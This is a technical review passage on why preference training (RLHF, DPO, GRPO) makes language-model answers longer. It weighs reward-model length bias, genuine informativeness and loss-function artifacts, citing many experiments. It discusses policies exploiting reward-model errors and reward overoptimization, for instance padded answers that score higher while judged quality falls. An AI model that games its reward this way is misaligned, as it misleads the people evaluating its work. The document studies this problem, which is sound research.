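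The higher β also lowered the reward on every dataset, and the simulated judges preferred the original runs. The stronger penalty held back useful changes along with length. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, found that a KL penalty raised the training reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence.

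If lengthening responses earns more reward per unit of KL divergence than other changes do, raising the KL penalty should shrink those other changes first. This seems to have happened on RLCD, where length stayed the same, the reward gain shrank by roughly 30%, and the share of that gain from within length buckets fell from 27% to 19%. The opposite happened on WebGPT, where the growth in length shrank by 85%, the reward gain shrank by less, and the within-bucket share rose.

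### Why length can cost more than the stopping decision

The runs that rewarded length alone are a cleaner test, because the slope of the reward is known. On WebGPT it was 1/156, or 0.0064 per token, up to the target of 156 tokens. At β = 0.04, the optimum is close to the target in both the geometric and the normal case, but the policy stopped at 118 tokens. With no penalty it reached 167, so the optimiser could lengthen responses that far, and the penalty must have restrained length more than either case predicts.

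Unfinished training probably isn't the main reason. Singhal and colleagues usually ran PPO for only 150 to 200 steps, but training for up to 400 generally brought no further gain in reward. In the standard runs, the KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training, as the penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

A likelier reason is that training a real policy changes its word choice as well as when it stops, and every extra token adds to the KL penalty for word choice. If word choice has drifted by a hypothetical 0.05 nats per token, an answer that is 130 tokens longer adds 6.5 nats. At β = 0.04, that is a penalty of 0.26, compared with 0.019 for stopping later. A longer answer therefore adds little penalty when the policy otherwise stays close to the reference, but adds more as the rest of its writing changes.

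The few published measurements of KL divergence against length come from 2024 DPO runs on small Pythia models, but they fit this account. Park and colleagues compared an ordinary run with one that had a length penalty, at the same β. After two epochs, the penalised policy wrote answers about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of the ordinary run's. If the divergence per token stayed the same, halving the length would by itself halve the total.

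Across all the runs in the same experiments, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length. Some policies trained with a low β and a length penalty wrote answers as short as those from policies trained with β = 0.5 and no penalty, yet had moved significantly further from the reference policy and won more comparisons. Length does seem to increase early in training, since the ordinary run's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, while the divergence kept rising long afterwards.

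Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, come closest to testing whether a tight KL penalty favours length. They sampled answers from each trained policy and measured how much length explained of the variation in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Length explained more when the KL budget was small, and more in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features first. Some correlation is automatic because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, but that doesn't explain why the correlation is stronger under a tighter budget. If the hypothesis is right, raising β reduces the policy's overall drift but increases the share of the remaining drift that length explains.

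## The case that longer answers are better answers

Limiting length helps only if the reward overstates the value of the extra text. Those who think longer answers are better argue that the reward is often justified, because people prefer these answers for the information they add, so correcting for length discards part of what the labellers valued. That could also explain why the reward based only on length did so well in 2023.

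### Summaries that stayed ahead after a control for length

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports on one of the first large RLHF projects, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People compared the models' summaries with the posters' own, and preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 70% of the time. That model had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered its estimated win rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a same-sized model trained only on example summaries.

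The part of a preference that length explains may reflect useful information rather than bias. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first ever date. In his own 21-word summary, he says that he is going to the beach, is terrified and wants to know what to bring and do. The trained model's 28-word summary adds that the date is tomorrow and that they are cycling there. It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information. Controlling for length can't separate the credit for the extra facts from the credit for the "Thanks!"

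When labellers scored the summaries on separate qualities, the RLHF models beat the supervised ones on accuracy, coherence and, most clearly, coverage. We would expect this if people liked the longer summaries for their content. The labellers don't seem to have been careless, since they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right length depends on how much the reader values brevity over coverage, and instructions to labellers can settle that. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers had to treat each summary's length as its budget, such as 100 tokens for one and 200 for another, and say which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. People can apparently set length aside when asked, so a preference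 for longer summaries under looser instructions may just be a preference for coverage.

All of Stiennon and colleagues' evidence concerns very short texts. The posters' summaries in their data had between 24 and 48 tokens, and the models had to stay below 48. A preference for 40-token summaries over 30-token ones is weak evidence about whether people would prefer summaries of 100 tokens.

### Information and padding

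Chat answers have far more room to grow, and the extra text can be informative or empty. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality an annotator sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x).$$

The first part, $D$, is desirability, which is how likely the annotator is to accept the answer given qualities such as its correctness, consistency and tone. By definition, it doesn't depend on length. The second part, $H$, is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

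Two 150-word answers about getting red wine out of a carpet could differ in how much information they contain. One might explain why to blot the stain instead of rubbing it, which cleaners to try in which order, and how to test them on a hidden patch. The other might contain only the advice to blot the stain, phrased three ways, with remarks in between about how upsetting spills can be. The first has more information mass. The second has hardly more than a one-line answer, and its repetition also makes it less desirable. If raters prefer the first answer to the one-line answer, and the one-line answer to the second, they aren't choosing by length.

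Hu and colleagues had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then had the same model judge each variant against its ordinary answers. Ordinary answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones. Answers written to be detailed won 66% of comparisons, compared with 16% for answers written to be concise.

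Twenty-five people who work with language models ranked the answers in the same order as GPT-4. They preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 62% of the time. They preferred the concise answer to the ordinary one only 11% of the time, even less often than GPT-4 did.

Ten widely used reward models ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. On average, they scored ordinary answers 2.08 points higher than concise ones, and detailed answers 0.86 points higher than ordinary ones. If these averages were gaps on a single Bradley-Terry scale, ordinary answers would beat concise ones 89% of the time, the same as the human figure, and detailed answers would beat ordinary ones 70% of the time, compared with 62% for humans. The calculation is crude because the ten models don't share a scale, but it suggests that they learned people's dislike of short answers about correctly but somewhat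 exaggerated their preference for long ones.

Hu and colleagues tested how much of the preference came from length by replacing the ordinary answer in each comparison with a GPT-4 answer from the same 200-word band as its rival. Human preference for the detailed answers fell from 62% to 56%, and preference for the concise ones rose from 11% to 30%. Both rates were then about half as far from 50% as before. Matching made less difference for a weaker model. Concise answers from Llama-3-70B won 6% of comparisons with ordinary GPT-4 answers and 7% with length-matched ones.

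The same method gives some support to preference training. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by about 40% and raised their win rates against GPT-4 by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against length-matched answers, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% as large. Most of each gain therefore came from something other than length, although GPT-4 was the judge.

The decomposition's weak point is its measure of information. Conditional entropy reflects how varied a text is, and an invented detail can add as much variety as a true one. A false detail should lower desirability, but only if the judge detects it. More information also doesn't always help. One AlpacaEval prompt asks whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words over one of about 200, while people preferred the shorter one.

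### Questions that call for longer answers

The tweet needs a brief verdict, but other questions need a lot of explanation. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) base their case on this difference. They argue that someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. A correction that suppresses length equally for both will make the first answer too short.

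The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT and divided the labelled pairs by whether labellers preferred the longer or the shorter answer. One correction balanced the training data by length. Another, ODIN, split the score into separate length and quality parts and discarded the length part. The last row of the table shows the results for the researchers' own adaptive method.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Errors where the longer answer won | Errors where the shorter answer won |
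|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where annotators had favoured the longer answer. Much of that increase follows from how Bu and colleagues divided the data. They put pairs where the longer answer won in one group and pairs where the shorter answer won in another, regardless of what the question called for. A rule that always picked the longer answer would never be wrong in the first group and always be wrong in the second, while a coin toss would be wrong half the time in both. Any reward model that relies less on length will therefore tend to do worse in the first group and better in the second.

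The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence. The reward model's accuracy fell by three to four points when the effect of length was removed. If length were only a distraction, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same. On Stack, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%, and it also fell when Bu and colleagues started from two other base models, but it hardly changed on a set of multi-turn conversations. So length helped to predict what annotators would choose, at least for these reward models, which weren't very accurate to begin with.

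The adaptive method puts length back in, by an amount that depends on the question. Its reward is

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is a quality score trained towards zero correlation with length, and $\ell$ is a length score trained towards a high correlation with it. The weight $p$ depends only on the prompt, and can be large for a request for a long explanation and close to zero for the question about garlic. For any one prompt, $p$ therefore sets how much lower in quality a longer answer can be and still score higher overall.

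On WebGPT, the adaptive version was one point more accurate than the uncorrected reward model. The gain looks fragile, because the adaptive version was less accurate than the uncorrected model in three of four further tests, though it beat both uniform corrections in all four. Bu and colleagues also compared four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Human ratings rose more with length in some forums than in others, and the adaptive model's reliance on length matched these differences more closely than ODIN's or the uncorrected model's did. Four forums aren't many, but this comparison doesn't depend on sorting pairs by the winner.

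They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies with the one trained against the uncorrected reward model. Average lengths are presumably in tokens.

| Policy | Average length | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Uncorrected reward | 261 | – | – |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
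| Adaptive reward | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The most successful policy wrote answers about 15% longer than the starting model's and 13% shorter than those from ordinary RLHF. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would have chosen the 261-token ones. The result is consistent with the view that, on WebGPT, part of the usual growth in length improves answers and the rest is excess.

### More complete answers that judges rated worse

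The rubric-trained model of Mahmoud and colleagues is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding coverage is fairly safe, which should hold if longer answers are better because they contain more. Its answers to medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters under GRPO. Three frontier models then rated answers from before and after training on a 7-point scale, without seeing the rubric. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

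| Quality | Before | After | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

These ratings come from the run with the more accurate grader. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid. In Hu and colleagues' terms, information mass rose, but desirability fell enough to outweigh the gain.

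Someone who favours longer answers could argue that the ratings were biased against them, because the scale for factual correctness counted false claims instead of measuring their share. Suppose that one claim in ten is false. An answer with ten claims then contains one false claim and scores about 5, while an answer with thirty contains three and scores about 3, although its claims are just as reliable. Something like this may have happened, because as training went on, answers that satisfied more of the rubric made more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly varied with rubric satisfaction. The judges also had instructions to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one.

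That instruction seems reasonable for a medical question, since a patient could act on any of the false claims. The instruction also doesn't explain the fall in relevance. I expect a more neutral prompt would shrink the overall decline, but I don't know whether it would reverse it.

The evidence is also thin because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration with a single random seed. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Still, all four main runs, covering two subjects and two graders, moved in the same direction.

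### Preferences beyond the lengths that raters saw

Within each subject, the run with more growth in length also had the larger fall in overall quality. In science, answers grew 1.6-fold and the overall rating fell by about 0.3 points with the better grader, compared with 2.4-fold and about 1.7 points with the worse one. In medicine, answers grew 2.8-fold and the rating fell by about 1.0 points with the better grader, compared with 4.1-fold and about 2.3 points with the worse one. The worse grader also gave credit for points that the answers had not really made, so length isn't the only difference between the runs.

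Hu and colleagues varied length more directly. They asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges, then had it compare those answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Average length | Won against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

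Longer answers won more often up to about 700 words. Suppose a reward model had learned from only the first four bands and extended the rise in log-odds between the third and fourth in a straight line. It would predict an 80% win rate at 913 words, but the actual rate was 67%. The dip from 71% to 67% could partly be noise, and GPT-4 may pad when it has to fill 800 words, which a trained policy needn't do. But the gap between 80% and 67% is too large to be noise in a sample of 805 prompts.

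Lamparth and colleagues' distinction between the audit distribution and the policy distribution therefore matters even when the labellers' preference is correct. Labellers may be right to prefer 300 words to 100, and the reward model may correctly score the longer answer higher, but neither summaries of fewer than 48 tokens nor Bu and colleagues' labelled pairs can show whether 600 words would be better still.

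## The case that the training objective lengthens answers by itself

Both explanations so far assume that answers grow because longer ones earn more reward. Some researchers instead attribute the growth to the loss, the formula that turns rewards or preferences into changes to the policy. A loss combines hundreds of tokens into one number per answer, and how it combines them can favour some lengths even when the reward doesn't. The argument differs between DPO, which sums over tokens, and GRPO, which averages over them.

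### The sum inside DPO

In DPO, the quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as an implicit reward. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes the implicit reward a sum:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose that training has made every token of two answers 0.05 nats more likely than under the reference policy, and that β is 0.1. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 0.5, and a 200-token answer has 1.0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer a 62% chance of being preferred, even though the per-token change is the same in both. If training had instead made every token 0.05 nats less likely, the shorter answer would have the 62% chance. Length therefore increases the size of the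 implicit reward, but the sign depends on whether training made the tokens more or less likely.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO makes models wordy because its implicit reward sums a term for every token. When the labellers' chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, the extra terms inflate the difference in implicit reward, Δ, and the pair contributes more to training. When the chosen answer is shorter, DPO underestimates Δ and learns less from the pair.

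The formula supports only part of this. DPO's update for a pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}})\big],$$

where σ is the logistic function. A longer chosen answer does put more tokens into the bracket. But an inflated Δ makes $\sigma(-\Delta)$ smaller, so DPO gives the pair less weight, as it does for any pair that it already gets right. The two effects pull in opposite directions.

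Summing log-probabilities over tokens may not be a mistake. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF, and deriving that result requires the log-probability of the whole answer. A longer answer would then have smaller changes per token. If the sum does lengthen answers, the cause must be how a real model learns from limited data.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues offers some evidence that the training objective lengthens answers by itself. They took two sets of 27,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers ranked by GPT. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They then used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before this training. Training on the longer set raised it to 51.0, while training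 on the shorter set lowered it to 40.6 and reduced accuracy at following formatting instructions from 37% to 6%.

A likely reason is that the "shorter" set offers DPO a shortcut. If a chosen answer has 100 tokens and a rejected one has 200, making every token in both 0.1 nats less likely gives implicit rewards of −1 and −2 at β = 0.1. The model then appears to favour the chosen answer without having learned why it was better. Making ordinary text less likely in general would reduce the loss but ruin the model. On the "longer" set, the shortcut would be to make both answers more likely, but this is soon limited because probabilities must add up to one. Lu and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the loss to count equal numbers of tokens from each answer, and the "shorter" set then gave a score of 49.7. The sum evidently affects what DPO learns, but these scores measure accuracy, so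 they are weak evidence about whether it makes answers longer.

### Where DPO's correlation with length appears

The main evidence on length comes from Park and colleagues, who used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two datasets. In HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. In TL;DR, the averages were 38 and 35. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β gave longer answers.

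Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward correlated weakly or not at all with length on the answers in the preference data. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward in the runs at β = 0.1. The researchers conclude that DPO exploits errors outside its training data much as ordinary RLHF does, even though it never uses a reward model to score new answers.

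Part of that contrast follows from the definition of KL divergence. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over a policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which can't be negative, and the same is true at each token. So each additional token, on average, either raises the implicit reward or leaves it unchanged. This isn't guaranteed for answers from other sources. A policy that has moved away from its reference, for whatever reason, should therefore show some correlation between length and implicit reward on its own samples, but may show none on the data.

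It is also hard to treat the implicit reward as the cause of the growth in length, because DPO defines that reward by how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference policy does. If the policy writes long answers more often than the reference policy, its implicit reward for them is higher whatever caused the change.

The results with a length penalty fit the arithmetic. Park and colleagues subtracted λ per token from the reward and repeated the derivation of DPO, which adds $\lambda(|y_{\text{chosen}}| - |y_{\text{rejected}}|)$ to Δ. When the chosen answer is longer, this term lowers the loss from the start, so the model learns less from the pair. With λ = 0.01, the value they used on HH, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The penalised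 policies' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. Yet according to Lamparth and colleagues, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance on the policies' own samples in 11 of the 12 penalised settings. If the correlation measured only a preference for length, a penalty that removed most of the growth should have weakened the correlation more.

The same experiments show better signs that DPO can over-optimise. On HH, the ordinary run's win rate peaked during the early jump in length, while the length-penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns length first and then struggles to learn subtler features, and that GPT-4, the judge, scored the early wordy answers too highly. This resembles the finding by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues that length explains more of the log ratio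 when the KL budget is small.

The penalty did worse on summaries, lowering the win rate on TL;DR from about 56% to about 45% at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues call the decreases on TL;DR statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one is significant. With 256 samples per policy, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports the second estimate, though each setting was trained only once.

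Lamparth and colleagues also cite a separate 2024 experiment in which Rafailov and others used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends each one. On TL;DR, searching a fixed DPO policy with more than five beams produced extremely long answers. But the same happened with PPO policies, so DPO's sum can't be the whole cause.

### Taking length out of the sum

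A penalty like the one above changes what the policy is rewarded for, so it can't show how much growth comes from the loss. SamPO, Lu and colleagues' remedy, is a closer test because it keeps the preference labels and changes only how many tokens are counted. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, SamPO picks 200 of the 300 at random and sums the log ratios over 200 tokens for each answer. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

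| Model and data | Before | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | – | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | – | 54 | 70 |

For Tulu 2, DPO lengthened answers by 110 tokens and SamPO by 77, so counting the same number of tokens from each answer in a pair removed 30% of the growth. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log ratios over each answer, then multiplying by the average length of the pair. The model trained this way wrote answers averaging 283 tokens, which removed 81% of the growth.

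The two estimates are far apart, and the higher one may overstate how much the loss lengthens answers. Averaging over tokens can introduce its own bias, because each token of a short answer counts for more than each token of a long one. In an extreme case, SimPO, which also averages over tokens, gave answers averaging 15 tokens on HH. Where the labellers' preferred reply was an offer to send some links, SimPO replied "Sure!" The averaged version of DPO also won slightly fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, while SamPO won more, both before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

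The other rows are harder to reconcile with a loss that lengthens answers by itself. DPO did not lengthen Llama 3's answers, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the model's extensive earlier preference training. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's. If the sum always favoured length, removing it should never make summaries longer.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar case. It proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length and introduces a modified loss that shortened outputs by 10% to 40%. Those percentages are of total length, so the cut could remove a small part of the growth in length or more than all of it.

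Lu and colleagues think the problem is specific to DPO, because in ordinary RLHF the reward is a single number for the whole answer, whatever its length. But the training algorithm still has to use that number to update the probabilities of individual tokens.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO rescales each answer's reward against the rest of its group, and the result is the answer's advantage. All the tokens of an answer share its advantage, and the original loss then divides by the answer's length. Leaving out the clipping, training increases

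$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$.

A policy might give two wrong answers to a maths problem equally often, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. Dividing by length pushes each token of the short answer down by 0.01 and each token of the long answer down by only 0.001. Training without the division would push both answers down equally, so they would stay equally common. Because the division reduces the push on the long answer more, the long answer becomes more common than the short one among the policy's wrong answers.

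The effect reverses for correct answers. A short correct answer is reinforced more strongly than a long one, so the policy learns to be brief when it is right. Because advantages within a group add up to zero, the two effects would cancel on average if right and wrong answers had the same mix of lengths and the policy could not tell which kind it was writing. Dividing by length lengthens wrong answers in particular, and it raises the average length only if the policy learns to write longer answers in the situations where it tends to fail.

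*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account. It compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that training on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found differences in performance between training on correct samples and training on incorrect ones. Length bias apparently didn't explain these differences, because the pattern was the same when the loss was corrected for that bias.

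Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the corrected loss in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They were responding to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspected that some of the growth came from dividing the loss by each answer's length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

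Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both losses, answers grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, as the argument about the division predicts, and accuracy stayed about as high. The corrected loss thus removed the growth that brought little improvement. The researchers plot this effect but don't give a percentage for it.

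Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the length division may not explain all of the effect. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with that division and 0.875 without it. If four in eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. Dr. GRPO therefore gives relatively less weight to the hardest questions, which may be the ones with the longest answers.

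The problem also affects PPO in practice. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all five divided the loss by the answer's length. PPO as defined sums over tokens and has no length bias, so growth under PPO had looked like independent evidence that longer reasoning emerges naturally. They think programmers may have carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Any earlier RLHF experiment that used such code would have had the same bias.

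By 2026 the flaw had become standard teaching material. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, says the original loss rewards longer wrong answers and lists Dr. GRPO among several named fixes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) still treats length bias in such losses as an unsolved problem. There seems to be little dispute that the bias exists, but much less evidence of how large it is outside mathematics.

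Averaging over tokens is the flaw in GRPO but a remedy in DPO because the two methods define reward differently. In GRPO the reward comes from outside the policy, and dividing by length distorts how strongly that reward acts on each answer. In DPO the reward is itself a sum over tokens, so dividing by length changes what the policy is trained to maximise.

### When a program checks the answer

Liu and colleagues' experiment is about as favourable to the loss explanation as any could be, because the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, regardless of length. With no learned reward to exploit, they had less reason to use a KL penalty, and they dropped it. Any growth in length must come from the loss or from the extra tokens being useful.

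Extra tokens are more likely to be useful here than in chat, because a model that writes out its reasoning can use them to split a problem into steps, try another method or catch a mistake. Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, with a fixed cap on answer length, and with their own method, GR³, which scales the reward down for longer answers. The table shows the model's results on AIME 2024, a hard competition, and on MATH500, a mostly easier set.

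| Training | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cap of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Cap of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

On MATH500, the tighter cap removed three quarters of the tokens at a cost of less than one point. On AIME, a similar cut cost 8.5 points, so at least some of the long reasoning was helping. GR³ used a third fewer tokens than GRPO on AIME and scored no worse, which suggests that plenty of the reasoning was still unnecessary. (AIME has only 30 problems a year, so three points is about one problem.)

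Li and colleagues have another explanation for the unnecessary part. A checker doesn't penalize length, so training favors a further thousand tokens if they raise the chance of a correct answer even slightly. This can happen without a biased reward or a biased loss. The loss printed in their paper sums over tokens without dividing by length, and they still describe answers that grow far beyond what accuracy requires.

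A reward from a checker doesn't always lengthen answers either: in Yin and colleagues' experiments, it made chat answers shorter.

### What a corrected loss leaves in chat

In chat, a reward model usually scores longer answers higher, so the division by length matters less. For example, if a 100-token answer has an advantage of −1 and a 200-token answer has an advantage of +1, GRPO pushes each token of the short answer down by 0.01 and each token of the long one up by 0.005, a combined push towards length of 0.015. Dividing both advantages by the average length of 150 would reduce this to 0.0133, or by about a ninth. The remaining push comes from the reward.

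Li and colleagues' chat runs support the same conclusion, because answers doubled in length under a loss that, as printed, has no division to correct. Liu and colleagues' survey of PPO shows that code can differ from the printed formula, but if Li and colleagues' code matches theirs, the division explains none of that growth. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against a reward model for harmlessness, answers did not get longer, as they should have if the loss lengthened answers regardless of the reward.

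The best estimates of how much of the growth the loss causes therefore come from DPO. Changing the count removed between 30% and 81% of the growth in one model, while another model's answers had not grown at all. For GRPO in chat, a direct test would train the same policy against the same reward model twice, with and without division by length, and keep division by the standard deviation in both runs. Liu and colleagues' comparison comes close, but it used mathematics problems and removed both divisions at once.

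## Whether the reward stays accurate at the lengths the policy reaches

Suppose we pad a correct 200-word answer to 400 words without adding any content. If the policy writes longer answers because it is exploiting the reward model, the reward should rise while people rate the answer the same or lower. If longer answers get more reward because they have more content, the reward should stay level or fall. The loss explanation is compatible with either result, because it doesn't depend on the reward being wrong.

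The accounts also predict different results for answers longer than any in the comparison data. If the policy is exploiting the reward, the score keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the extra length. If longer answers are better, scores and preferences should rise and level off together. If scores match preferences at every length but answers still grow past the point people like, the loss is the most likely cause.

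### What accuracy on held-out pairs leaves out

Held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they share its range of lengths and any tendency for the longer answer to win. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons from HH and tested them on about 5,000 more. The longer answer won in 58% of the test pairs. The table compares their ordinary reward models with versions corrected for length.

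| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than chance when labellers had preferred the shorter answer, yet its overall accuracy was within a percentage point of the corrected version's. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would think the two models were interchangeable.

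Overall accuracy is the fairest test of whether length carried information about quality, as it was for Bu and colleagues' results. The correction barely changed it here, whereas the uniform corrections lowered it by three to four points on WebGPT.

Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can also produce very different policies, because one of them can be badly wrong on the responses the policy generates. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on mathematics, where they could check the policy's final answers. Two of these models scored 67.9% and 66.1% on held-out pairs. After PPO against the first, the policy's accuracy was 67.8%, close to its starting accuracy of 66.9%. PPO against the second cut it to 48.0%, and the predicted reward diverged sharply from the true results. The paper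 doesn't break this failure down by length, so length may have had little to do with it.

### Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

Correlation between reward and length is a more specific check than accuracy, but the pooled version can mislead. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Score at 100 tokens | Score at 200 tokens | Score at 300 tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
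| Explain to a child how aeroplanes fly | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| What gives garlic its spice? | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both prompts pooled (average score) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The pooled correlation is zero, but a policy trained on these scores would write more about aeroplanes and less about garlic. Its average length would probably rise too, because the garlic answer can't shrink below a few words and the aeroplane answer can keep growing. (Averaging the two within-prompt correlations also gives zero, so an average close to zero isn't proof that length has no effect.)

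Pooling can also produce the opposite error, a correlation that an optimiser can't exploit because it comes only from differences between questions.

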